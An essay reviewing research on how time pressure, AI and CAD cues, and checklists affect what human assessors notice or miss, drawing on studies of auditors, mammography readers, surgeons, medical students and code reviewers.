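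Later tests gave Easterbrook's account mixed support. In *Interaction of Arousal and Task Difficulty upon Perceptual Restriction*, people did a central task while estimating how many black dots surrounded it, and half the participants kept a hand in ice water. The cold made their estimates worse when the central task was fairly easy, as Easterbrook would predict, but better when it was extremely difficult. *Cognitive tunneling* (1983) put the main task itself at the edge of the field of view, and high school students did it either alone or in front of an audience that was evaluating them. The results partly supported the prediction that stress would not hurt their performance there. If that is right, people under stress miss whatever they treat as secondary, wherever it appears. An assessor who sees the job as confirming a list would then be more likely to miss anything not on it.

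Auditors, who check companies' accounts for errors and fraud, often work to deadlines. In *The effect of time pressure on auditor attention to qualitative aspects*, Braun (2000) gave auditors two tasks. The main task was to collect documentary evidence of how often the accounts were wrong, and the secondary task was to notice whether the errors looked like signs of fraud. Under time pressure, auditors kept up the main task at the expense of the secondary one. An auditor working this way could count the errors well without suspecting that any were deliberate.

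Mocadlo (2016), in *How Do Auditors Order Their Tasks*, gave experienced auditors a single time limit for two tasks. They had to check whether a company had recorded its sales correctly, which has a right answer, and assess an estimate in its accounts, which takes judgment. Auditors tended to start with the sales. Among those who did, a tighter limit lowered the quality of work on the estimate but not on the sales. Among those who started with the estimate, it lowered the quality of both about equally. Telling auditors that the estimate carried a high risk of error did not change the order they chose or improve their work on the estimate.

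Mocadlo explains this by pointing out that a reviewer can easily tell whether somebody checked the sales records, but not whether somebody thought hard about an estimate. An auditor short of time can therefore cut effort on the estimate with less fear of getting caught, even without becoming less attentive. Hazard analysts face a similar choice, because a reviewer can easily verify a signature beside every suggested risk but not an honest search for other risks. Evaluators with a few days to test a frontier model also face one when they can either complete a fixed set of tests or probe for something unexpected.

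Instructions also affect what people leave out. Mocadlo describes an experiment by McDaniel in which auditors worked under time pressure. Those with a structured programme of steps dropped some steps entirely and completed the rest, while those with a looser programme were more likely to do part of every step and finish none. Skipping whole steps is easier to repair, because a supervisor can see which ones are missing.

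Other experiments found less harm, and some found a benefit. *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting* (Pietsch and Messier, 2017) describes an experiment by Glover in which time pressure made auditors pay less attention to irrelevant information, so they worked more efficiently without becoming less effective. Easterbrook's proposal allows for this kind of benefit. The paper also describes a large body of theory in which moderate time pressure improves judgment and only heavy pressure damages it. On that view, cutting a 40-hour analysis to 36 hours might do no harm, but cutting it to 15 would.

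Asare and colleagues, whom Pietsch and Messier also cite, found that auditors under time pressure did less testing, and in less depth, but did not reduce its breadth. This is evidence against the idea that time pressure always narrows what people examine. It is consistent with Braun's result if auditors keep testing the areas they were trained to cover and drop what nobody has explicitly asked for, but neither experiment tested this. The evidence on warnings is also mixed. Coram and colleagues found that auditors skipped sample items only where the risk of error was low, but the auditors in Mocadlo's experiment did not respond to a higher risk.

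### Hurried people with automated advice

None of these auditors had a tool that suggested answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each image. In both sessions, they worked under time pressure on half of the images.

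A common way of measuring how far advice moves people is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists gave the AI's estimates significantly more weight when they had to hurry. A pathologist who first says 40 percent, sees the AI's 60 and settles on 50 has given the AI a weight of 0.5. In about 7 percent of cases, a pathologist replaced a correct first estimate with a wrong one after the AI gave wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The AI still improved accuracy overall and made up for some of the accuracy that pathologists lost when they hurried without it.

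Siddique expects much the same of hurried engineers with an AI draft. The pathologists' results are some evidence that he is right about reliance, but they are not evidence of narrowing. The pathologists had to give one number per image, and the AI suggested a number for every image, so there was no unsuggested risk for them to miss.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports a similar pattern among people who compared faces with help from a simulated automated system. They followed the system most under the greatest time pressure, which is also when it helped them most. They did not accept significantly more of its errors when hurried, but it made so few that the experiment could easily have missed an increase.

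Researchers disagree about how generally time pressure increases reliance on tools. *Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence for this effect "robust" and uses the effect to test a new measure of reliance. The measure's designers gave 20 people one hour and 20 others four hours to build web applications with any AI tools they liked, and expected the hurried group to score higher. Rosbach and colleagues call the findings mixed and cite an experiment in which people relied on automation less when time was critical. The effect may also depend on which part of the task is shortened. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), which covers emergency medicine, cites studies in which people relied more on an AI when they had little time to look at a case before it advised them, and followed it less blindly when they had enough time afterwards.

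*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) reports an experiment that comes close to the four-group test that would show whether haste increases narrowing. In it, 45 novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, with either five or ten seconds for each bag. Everyone did half of the trials with an automated aid, which indicated whether the bag contained a threat and was right 85 percent of the time. People uncovered each image a piece at a time with a mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of it they had inspected.

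The group with five seconds performed worse and inspected less of the bags that held no weapon. The aid did not make up for the shorter time, and people did worse with it overall than without it. The researchers had also placed 70 percent of the weapons in the same quarter of the image, and people found these faster and more accurately than weapons elsewhere. Experience alone can evidently influence where people look, but the study had no comparison group whose weapons were evenly spread, so it is unclear whether people became worse at finding weapons outside that quarter.

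A weapon that the aid doesn't flag corresponds to a risk that a tool doesn't suggest. If the aid caused people to miss more of these weapons when they were hurried, time pressure would have increased narrowing. But nearly all the aid's errors were false alarms, and it missed only one of the 30 weapons in each block of trials. Each person completed two such blocks and so saw only two weapons that the aid had missed. This gave fewer than 50 cases in total for each time limit, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

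## Marks on medical images and what readers miss outside them

Mammograms offer better evidence than the luggage images about risks that a tool doesn't suggest, because researchers can pick out the cancers that the software left unmarked. Most newer computer-aided detection (CAD) software uses machine learning, and researchers usually call it AI.

### From the first glance to the decision

Radiologists take in a whole image before they search it. *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance* describes Nodine and Kundel's 1978 model of this process. Readers first compare the image with a mental map of normal anatomy and notice what looks out of place. Experts can recognise an abnormal image in about a quarter of a second. Readers then scan the suspicious places in detail and finally decide what they have found.

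A cue can influence both how readers scan an image and what they decide. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, explain the effect on scanning with a "priority map", a mental ranking of the places worth looking at. A red box stands out so strongly that it goes to the top. If readers find nothing there, they move down the ranking until they find a target or reach their quitting threshold. They may therefore stop before reaching an unmarked cancer lower in the ranking.

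One of their experiments asked people to say whether each mass they found was cancerous or benign. People were more likely to call a cancer benign when the box was somewhere else on the image, so the misplaced cue seems to have affected their decisions even about cancers they had found.

Readers look at most of the cancers they miss. Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, tracked the eyes of 12 Dutch screening radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. Without AI, they failed to recall the woman in 165 of the 900 readings of mammograms with cancer. In about 21 of these they never looked at the area around the cancer, in about 50 they looked for a second or less, and in about 94 they looked for longer. So if the absence of a mark makes a doubtful shape seem harmless, an aid could make readers miss more unmarked cancers without changing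 where they look.

### Cues that are right, wrong or absent

The simplest comparison, between cancers with a computer-aided detection (CAD) mark and cancers without one, can be very misleading. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008), a British study, found that readers recalled 82 percent of the marked cancers and 15 percent of the rest. But the readers had examined every mammogram without CAD before they saw any marks. CAD had also marked 94 percent of the cancers that radiologists found at the original screening, but only 17 percent of those found later. Most of the unmarked cancers were probably hard or impossible to see at the time, with or without software.

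Kunar and Watson, psychologists at the University of Warwick, got round this by pasting pictures of masses onto normal mammograms, which let them choose which masses to cue with a red box. They put 60 percent of the masses inside a box, 20 percent outside a box, and 20 percent on images with no box. The readers came from the university's pool of volunteers, had no experience with mammograms, and learned to recognise the masses in a short training session.

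Each of the three experiments had 40 participants. Masses appeared in half the images in the first two experiments and in 10 percent in the third. In all three, people missed the fewest masses when the cue was correct. In the first, they missed the most when the cue box was in the wrong place.

Kunar and Watson mainly wanted to know whether a warning would help. In each experiment, half the people read that the cues were useful and half read about their dangers. A mild warning, that the cues could cause people to miss a cancer if used incorrectly, made no difference. In the second experiment, the warned group read that the cues were often wrong and that they should ignore them. This group missed fewer cancers outside the boxes than the group told to use the cues, and no more inside them. The evidence for the reduction was weak (p = 0.04), and some of the difference could have come from encouraging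 the other group to use the cues. When only 10 percent of the images contained a cancer, the same strong warning reduced false alarms but not misses.

That last result is discouraging, because fewer than one in a hundred women at a screening has cancer. But the volunteers in the second experiment spent an average of less than two seconds on each image, while the Dutch radiologists spent about half a minute. A warning might help more when the reader has time to act on it.

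A red box attracts the eye, so perhaps a less noticeable cue would do less harm. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the boxes with a line of text beside the image. They recruited 152 people, again not radiologists, and divided them among four experiments. Each person saw 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The software correctly flagged 20 of the cancers, missed the other 10, and wrongly flagged 90 of the 270 healthy images.

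| Experiment | People | Message on flagged images | Message on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | Cancer Present | None |
| 2 | 39 | Cancer Likely | None |
| 3 | 38 | Cancer Present | Cancer Absent |
| 4 | 36 | Cancer Likely | Cancer Not Likely |

In the four experiments combined, people missed more of the cancers that the software had not flagged. The difference was larger when every image carried a message, and people in those experiments also missed more cancers overall. An explicit all-clear seems to do more harm than no message. If the same is true of hazard analysis, an AI draft that states "no hazards identified" beside a subsystem would be worse than one that leaves the subsystem out.

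In one of the four experiments, by contrast, people who saw "Cancer Likely" on flagged images and nothing on the rest missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones. Patterson and Kunar considered whether the hesitant wording had made people doubt the software, but the same wording had no such effect in experiment 4, and they could not explain the result. People missed the fewest cancers in experiment 1, where a definite message appeared only when the software suspected a cancer.

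A gap in detection between flagged and unflagged cancers does not by itself show that cues narrow attention, because the cues may only have helped readers find the flagged ones. Neither of these Warwick studies had a comparison group that never saw a cue, but Kunar and Watson cite earlier experiments that did, including one by Drew and colleagues. In those experiments, people using CAD missed more cancers when it was wrong than people working without it.

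Imaging Technology News (2023) reported on a study in which wrong advice from an AI impaired readers of mammograms at every level of expertise. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 to 39 percent, or from about ten cancers to between five and six.

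The same people judged the same cancers with and without the tool, which makes this the most direct evidence of narrowing in experienced readers. But part of the fall may have occurred because the readers became more reluctant to recall anyone, which would make them miss some cancers whether or not the AI had marked them. The set also included 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, and the readers correctly cleared 39 percent of these in the second session, up from 21 percent. If they had simply followed the marks, they should have recalled more of these women.

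The scores beside the marks may also have reassured the readers, as a low score may work like the Warwick message "Cancer Not Likely". AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers recalled the woman without AI, and two did with it. The study had no second group that read the images twice without AI, so it is unclear how much of the change came from repetition alone.

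### Where radiologists look

If cues narrow the search itself, eye tracking should show readers covering less of the image. Two studies measured this and got opposite results.

The radiologists in the Dutch study saw the AI's overall risk category as soon as they opened a case, and could click a button to display its marks. They were more accurate with the AI. The chance that a reader would rate a random mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than a random one without cancer rose from 0.93 to 0.97. They also spent more time looking at the cancers and looked at less of the breast.

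In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists looked for lung nodules and masses on 180 chest X-rays, with and without boxes that imitated CAD. With the boxes, their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs and they took 4.9 seconds longer.

| | Gommers | Matsumoto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 12 | 3 |
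| Images in the main analysis | 150 mammograms | 96 chest X-rays, all with a correct box |
| Which session came first | Without AI | With boxes |
| Area covered, with cues | 9.5%, down from 11.1% | Up 10.5 points |
| Time looking at the lesion, with cues | 5.4 s, up from 4.4 s | Up 1.3 s |
| Time per case, with cues | 30.8 s, against 29.4 s (no significant change) | Up 4.9 s |

Matsumoto and colleagues suggest that cues may affect different kinds of image in different ways. Session order is a simpler explanation, because in each study all readers did the two sessions in the same order, and coverage was greater in whichever came first. People who have already read a set of images may look around less the second time, even if weeks have passed and they don't remember individual cases. With cues, readers spent more time on lesions in both studies, whatever the order, so that finding is more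 reliable.

The coverage figure from the chest X-rays is also limited because the main analysis included only lesions with a correct box, so it doesn't show how thoroughly the radiologists searched when the box was missing. Their accuracy on the 12 X-rays that had a lesion but no box gives a better idea. One radiologist found eight of these lesions in the session without boxes and only two in the session with them. The other two found slightly more in the session with boxes, going from seven to eight and from five to seven.

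The radiologist whose detection fell had found 95 of the 96 correctly boxed lesions, and typically spent about five seconds on each of those images, while the other two spent 13 to 15. Twelve lesions are too few to prove much. But the three readers' combined total fell only from 20 to 17, so the total alone would not show that one of them had almost stopped finding unboxed lesions.

The Dutch study could hardly have detected narrowing, because its AI flagged nearly all the cancers, so radiologists could search less of the breast without missing more of them. The AI was more accurate on these mammograms than the radiologists were, with or without its help, and it put none of the 75 cancers in its low-risk category. It rated four as intermediate risk, and recalls of these fell slightly with the AI's help, from 22 to 19 out of 48 readings. For one of the four, a poorly defined mass, recalls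 fell from eight to four of the 12 radiologists. Recalls of the 59 cancers that the AI rated as very high risk rose from 634 to 677 out of 708.

Taib and colleagues also tracked their readers' eyes. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, concludes from their results that "the visual search itself contracted", but the change was small. On cancers that the AI had missed, the rate of fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second. Over the 25 seconds that readers typically spent on an image without marks, that is a difference of less than one fixation. Fixations also became about two hundredths of a second shorter, though the published accounts disagree on whether this happened with the missed cancers or with the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked.

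Changes this small seem unlikely to explain why readers caught little more than half as many of these cancers as before. More likely, they still looked at many of the cancers and, seeing no mark, decided nothing was wrong.

### Findings that nobody was looking for

All these readers were looking for the kind of thing the software was designed to mark. A scan can also contain something that readers aren't looking for and the software isn't designed to mark. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while concentrating on another task. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) reviewed 14 papers on it in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*.

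In the best-known study, Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for lung nodules. They had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, to the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists (83 percent) did not report it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

Because gorillas don't appear in real lung scans, Williams and colleagues used findings that matter to patients. They asked 50 radiologists to mark lung nodules on seven chest scans, the last of which also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Of the 50, 33 did not report the mass and 15 did not report the lymph nodes. Years of experience made no difference. Hults and colleagues also cite a case in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists who had to look for and rule out melanoma missed signs of iron poisoning from a metal object.

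To show that the assigned task caused these misses, the experiments would also need radiologists who read the same scans with no particular target. Another study came closer to this comparison by telling some radiologists that the patients were liver donors and others that they were kidney donors. The radiologists searched the donated organ more thoroughly but did not find significantly more abnormalities in it than in the other organ.

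Two surgical experiments compared people working with and without a tool. In one, surgeons and trainees steered a camera to a target inside a model head, some with the anatomy outlined over the picture. The outlines made them more accurate, but only one of the 15 who had them noticed either a stray screw or an optic nerve in a dangerous position, compared with 12 of the 17 who worked without them. In the other, nine of ten medical students and junior doctors noticed a surgical clip without guidance, compared with 14 of 40 with guidance. Ten of those 40 had their guidance on a separate screen, and only four of the ten noticed the clip, so the explanation can't just be that the graphics covered it.

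A third experiment, in which participants watched a video of an operation without handling any equipment, found no effect of the overlay. Having a second task did affect what they noticed. Of those who had to count the instruments' movements, 3 of 39 noticed a swab at the edge of the picture, compared with 16 of 34 who just watched. Using a tool may therefore distract people more than seeing its output does, which would fit Siddique's description of the engineer who spends most of the effort checking an AI draft.

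Hults and colleagues criticize much of this work. Many of the studies hid two surprises in the same scene, and someone who notices one may start looking for more. Radiologists also know that they should report incidental findings, so they may be dividing their attention rather than being blind to the unexpected. Tests of vigilance and attention help predict who will miss a second expected target, but across 38 articles, measures of cognitive ability hardly predicted who would notice something unexpected. A hospital probably can't solve the problem of missed unexpected findings by hiring more attentive people.

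CAD that marks only lung nodules gives its user much the same focus as the radiologists had in the gorilla study. The surgical experiments are a reason to worry about this, but they tested navigation aids, and reading a scan is a different task.

A correct cue can also lead to a miss through satisfaction of search, when people find one target and stop looking for others. A mark that leads the reader straight to the first abnormality might make this more likely. Screening studies would rarely show the effect, because most of them score whether the reader recalled the woman, and finding one of two cancers is enough for that. In the Dutch study, 12 of the 75 women with cancer had more than one lesion, and the radiologists could mark only one suspicious area per view. Missing a second cancer does limited harm in screening, since the hospital examines every recalled woman again. When an engineer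 finds only one of two hazards in a valve, there may be no second examination.

### Gains and losses in screening

Readers who use AI tend to move towards its verdicts, whether they are right or wrong. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) showed this with 758 Swedish mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Three breast radiologists did the full routine of two readings and a discussion, first without AI and later with it.

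With AI, the radiologists recalled 284 of the 379 women with cancer, down from 307 without it. They caught 16 cancers they had missed before, but missed 39 others they had found. They also recalled 53 healthy women instead of 124, and their average time per mammogram fell from 21 seconds to 13. The AI on its own, set as it would be for ordinary screening, flagged fewer cancers and fewer healthy women than the radiologists did in either session, so their results had moved towards the AI's on both counts.

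The radiologists mostly reversed judgments they had been unsure of. One radiologist withdrew 97 of 201 mild suspicions but only 5 of 50 stronger ones, and 68 of the 97 withdrawals were correct. In the Dutch study, the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, and moving towards its assessments helped them.

Only a trial in routine screening can show whether the gains outweigh the losses. Pesapane reports that American clinics widely adopted earlier versions of CAD, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. Recent results are better. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned women in the Swedish programme to screening with AI or to the standard reading by two radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the AI sent low-risk and intermediate-risk mammograms to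 one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an early analysis of 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the later rates as 6.4 and 5.0, with 44 percent less reading for radiologists and no significant rise in false alarms. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, so the AI was not just finding more harmless ones.

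Finding more cancers does not rule out narrowing, as the ten risks showed. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. If the AI had led radiologists to overlook many unmarked cancers, the AI group should have had more interval cancers. It had 12 percent fewer, a difference small enough to be chance, so the trial gives no sign of net harm. Narrowing is still possible, because radiologists could have missed more unmarked cancers and fewer marked ones. The trial also changed both how many people read each mammogram and what they saw on it, so the effect of the marks alone remains unknown.

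A rough calculation shows how heavy losses on unmarked cancers can coexist with a higher total. Suppose that AI raises the chance of catching a marked cancer by 6 percentage points, as it did for the highest-risk cancers in the Dutch study, and lowers the chance of catching an unmarked one by 32 points, as in the study by Taib and colleagues. If the AI marks a share *p* of all cancers, the total rises when

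6*p* > 32(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above 84 percent. The two figures come from different readers and from unusually difficult sets of images, so 84 percent is not a forecast. But a programme can clearly come out ahead while its readers get much worse at finding the few cancers that the AI leaves out.

Those few are also likely to be the ones people find hard. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that a recent AI gave its highest risk score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 44.5 percent of interval cancers. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, an AI marked the right place for 16 of 46 interval cancers and marked only the wrong place for another 11. Many interval cancers are invisible at screening, but help would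 be most useful with the visible ones, and that is where a reader who relies on the marks gets the least.

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, avoided the problem by not showing radiologists the AI's results while they read, so the AI could not influence their initial search. Two radiologists judged each mammogram as usual, and the AI acted as a third reader. Cases that the AI scored high enough went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged them. This method found more cancers than conventional reading did.

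## Checklists and instructions as reminders

Hiding an AI's results until radiologists have finished reading an image keeps the results from influencing their search, but it also means the AI can't remind them what to look for. People often fail to look for things they know how to find. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, asked 182 software developers what they look for when they review code, and only nine mentioned security. When later asked about security, 111 said they always consider it. Some may have wanted to give a respectable answer, but many probably did care about security and hadn't thought of it.

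Suggestions could widen attention instead of narrowing it. A list helps assessors find the risks that are on it, and it might help them find others too. Reading about one fault may remind an assessor of similar, unlisted faults. Assessors who no longer have to keep the familiar risks in mind may also have more attention left for unfamiliar ones. Testing these ideas requires measuring how many unlisted risks people find, which few experiments on checklists do.

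### Steps to carry out and things to look for

Some checklists list steps to carry out, like the one a pilot works through before take-off. Others list things to look for, such as hazards or diseases. A list of steps can be complete because its writers decide what the steps are, and a crew that has carried them all out has finished the job. But nobody can write a complete list of what might be wrong with a new chemical plant, so an engineer who has ticked every line may still have missed the worst hazard.

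People sometimes use the success of checklists that remind users of steps to defend checklists that suggest possibilities to consider. Ely, Graber and Croskerry, in *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors* (2011), point out that pilots and nuclear plant operators are also prone to faulty thinking and have reduced their errors with checklists. They extend the idea to diagnosis, and one of the checklists they describe lists diseases to consider for a given symptom. Such a list may well be a good idea, but the success of checklists that remind pilots to set the flaps is not evidence for it.

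The best-known evidence comes from surgery. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization (WHO). Surgical teams go through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm, for example, that the patient has received any antibiotics needed and that no sponge is missing. Eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before they introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the rate of major complications fell from 11 to 7 percent.

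The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other changes at the same time may have contributed. The researchers had also told each hospital where its safety practices fell short, and the hospitals trained their staff. At the four hospitals in high-income countries, the death rate fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, but the change was not statistically significant.

A much larger study found far less benefit. Hospitals in Ontario introduced surgical checklists between 2008 and 2010, as the province prepared to publish how often each hospital used them. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before the change with three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering about 216,000 operations. The death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82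 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. The checklists could have lowered the odds of death by as much as 20 percent or raised them by as much as 3 percent. This range rules out a halving like the one in the WHO study, but not a modest benefit. Ontario's patients also had less to gain, because their death rate before the checklist was already slightly below the rate in the WHO study after it.

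*International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist* attributes Ontario's result to a rapid rollout with "little organized implementation" and contrasts it with South Carolina, where a more sustained effort cut deaths by 22 percent. But Urbach and colleagues report that 97 of the 101 hospitals used a special programme or training to introduce the checklist. Staff may also have ticked steps without doing them. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals later reported using the checklist in 99 or 100 percent of operations. Haynes and colleagues recorded six safety measures separately. Even with the checklist, only 57 percent of patients received all six, up from 34 percent.

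This dispute is about how reliably staff do things that everyone agrees they should do. Neither study measured whether surgical teams noticed dangers that were not on the list. The WHO checklist does include a few open-ended items that prompt staff to look for risks nobody has written down. Before the first cut, for example, the surgeon describes any critical or unexpected steps, and the anaesthesia staff raise concerns specific to the patient. These items may have saved lives, but the death rates can't show which of the 19 items had an effect.

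### Lists of possible diagnoses

*Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) measured what happens when the correct diagnosis is missing from the checklist. Ninety fourth-year medical students in Berlin diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. For each patient, the students could order any of 30 tests before giving a diagnosis.

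The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. Thirty students gave only a final diagnosis. Another 31 also had to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them. The remaining 29 did the same using a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the right one for only three of the six patients. The list had two versions, so each patient's diagnosis was on it for some students and missing for others. The researchers warned the students that the list might not include the right diagnosis.

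| | No list | Wrote down their ideas, no list | List with the right diagnosis | List without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final diagnosis | 49% | 53% | 75% | 43% |
| Right diagnosis among those written down | – | 69% | 89% | 66% |
| Average confidence (10 to 100) | 59 | 65 | 73 | 68 |
| Average time per patient | 2 min 59 s | 3 min 28 s | 3 min 52 s | 4 min 20 s |

The list helped a great deal when it contained the right diagnosis. When it didn't, students did slightly worse than those with no list, but the difference could be chance. After adjusting for how hard each case was, Kämmer and colleagues estimated a loss of 3 percentage points, with a margin from a loss of 15 to a gain of 9. The trial therefore doesn't demonstrate narrowing, but it doesn't rule out fairly serious narrowing either. It also provides no evidence that a list frees people's attention for what isn't on it.

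The incomplete list hardly affected whether students thought of the missing diagnosis. Students given the list wrote it down in 66 percent of cases, compared with 69 percent for students who wrote down their ideas without a list. But they chose it as their final answer in only 43 percent of cases, compared with 53 percent. If that difference is real, some students wrote down the right answer and then rejected it, perhaps because the printed diagnoses seemed more credible than their own. Radiologists who look at an unmarked cancer and dismiss it may be making a similar mistake.

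Students with a list were also about ten points more confident, after adjustment, than students without one, whether or not the list included the right diagnosis. The warning that the list might be incomplete did not prevent this. Shortened fault trees gave people a similar false sense of completeness.

On average, such a list is probably still worth having. Let *q* be the share of patients whose diagnosis is on it. In the trial, the list raised the share of correct diagnoses by 26 points for these patients and lowered it by 6 points for the rest, so it does more good than harm when

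26*q* > 6(1 − *q*),

which means when *q* is above 19 percent. At the pessimistic ends of both margins, the gain is 11 points and the loss 15, and *q* has to be above 58 percent. Seventeen common causes of breathlessness would probably cover more patients than that in an emergency department. Any harm would fall on patients with unusual conditions, whom doctors already find hardest to diagnose.

Requiring students to write down alternatives achieved little by itself. They listed fewer than four diagnoses per patient, about as many as people in earlier studies considered without a prompt. Their accuracy was not significantly better than that of students who gave only a final answer. People who are told to consider other possibilities still have to work out for themselves which ones they have overlooked.

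Other trials of diagnostic checklists have had mixed results. A brief from AHRQ, the US government's health care quality research agency, describes several studies in which a checklist reduced errors in reading electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). One item on the checklist was to calculate the heart rate. A recording has a limited number of features to check, so this checklist is close to a list of steps. Across checklists that supply medical knowledge, the brief reports effects that were often small or limited to some clinicians.

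*Diagnostic Errors* reports that a list of possible diagnoses made no significant difference to trainees in oral and maxillofacial surgery. Halving their time from 30 minutes to 15 also made no significant difference, but this was a weak test of time pressure. Trainees given 30 minutes averaged only 68 seconds per case, compared with 52 seconds for those given 15, so most of them can't have felt very rushed.

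A checklist can also make people stricter. In *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists*, therapists diagnosed mental disorders from written case descriptions. Those with checklists were more confident and more accurate overall. They less often diagnosed a disorder that wasn't there, but more often missed one that was. This may be because they took a single unmet criterion as enough to rule a disorder out.

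Radiologists have tried checklists to reduce satisfaction of search (stopping after the first find). The idea came from an experiment in which readers who said aloud what they were looking at unexpectedly avoided the problem, perhaps because they were working through a checklist of their own. *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* (2006) tested a formal checklist with 20 readers, who judged 57 chest X-rays twice, once with an artificial nodule added and once without. The checklist did not help. *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities* (2016) points out that readers had to turn away from the image to use it.

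### Asking reviewers to look for security flaws

A reminder can also be much more general than a list of answers. In *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), 150 people reviewed 160 lines of Java code that registered users of a web service. Most were software engineers, and 71 percent had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers had planted two security flaws in the code. If a database error occurred, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break.

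The researchers randomly assigned the reviewers to four groups. One group just reviewed the code. Another read that the researchers were interested in security issues, along with a definition of a software vulnerability. The other two groups read the same instruction and also had to work through a checklist, marking each item yes, no or irrelevant. One checklist had 22 items, and the other had only the seven of those that applied to this code. Both included items that pointed to the planted flaws.

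| Group | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and tailored seven-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues write that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a flaw, but this figure refers to odds rather than probability. Odds are the number of times an event happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. Without the instruction, 8 reviewers found at least one flaw and 25 found none, so the odds were 0.32. In the three groups with the instruction, 84 found at least one and 33 found none, so the odds were about 2.5, or eight times as high. The probability rose about threefold, from 24 to 72 percent. For the password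 in the log, which almost nobody noticed without the instruction, the probability rose about fifteenfold.

A threefold rise from one instruction is still large, and Braz and colleagues cite a similar result among people writing code. Naiakshina and colleagues gave 40 computer science students a programming task that involved storing passwords, but told only half of them to make the solution secure. Of the 20 students given that instruction, 12 took some security measures, while none of the other 20 stored the passwords securely.

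The checklists added nothing significant to the instruction, even when every item applied to the code. The 76 reviewers with a checklist found each flaw about as often as the 41 who had only the instruction. The comparison has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way, so it excludes a second gain as large as the one from the instruction, which was about 40 points for each flaw. A modest benefit remains possible.

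The reviewers' explanations suggest why the checklists helped so little. Some said they had returned to code they had passed over because of a checklist item. Others lacked the knowledge to use the checklist. A question about weak algorithms only helps someone who knows which algorithms are weak, and one reviewer who missed the weak algorithm had considered MD5 and thought "it was a good choice". A few reviewers read the checklist only after finishing their review, or ignored it.

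The instruction may work less well in ordinary use. People who read that an experiment is about security can guess that there is something to find, and people search harder when they expect a target. A developer who saw the same sentence above every piece of code they reviewed, most of it without a serious flaw, might soon stop noticing it. The participants may also have been unusually motivated, since 357 of the 522 people who opened the experiment left before the end.

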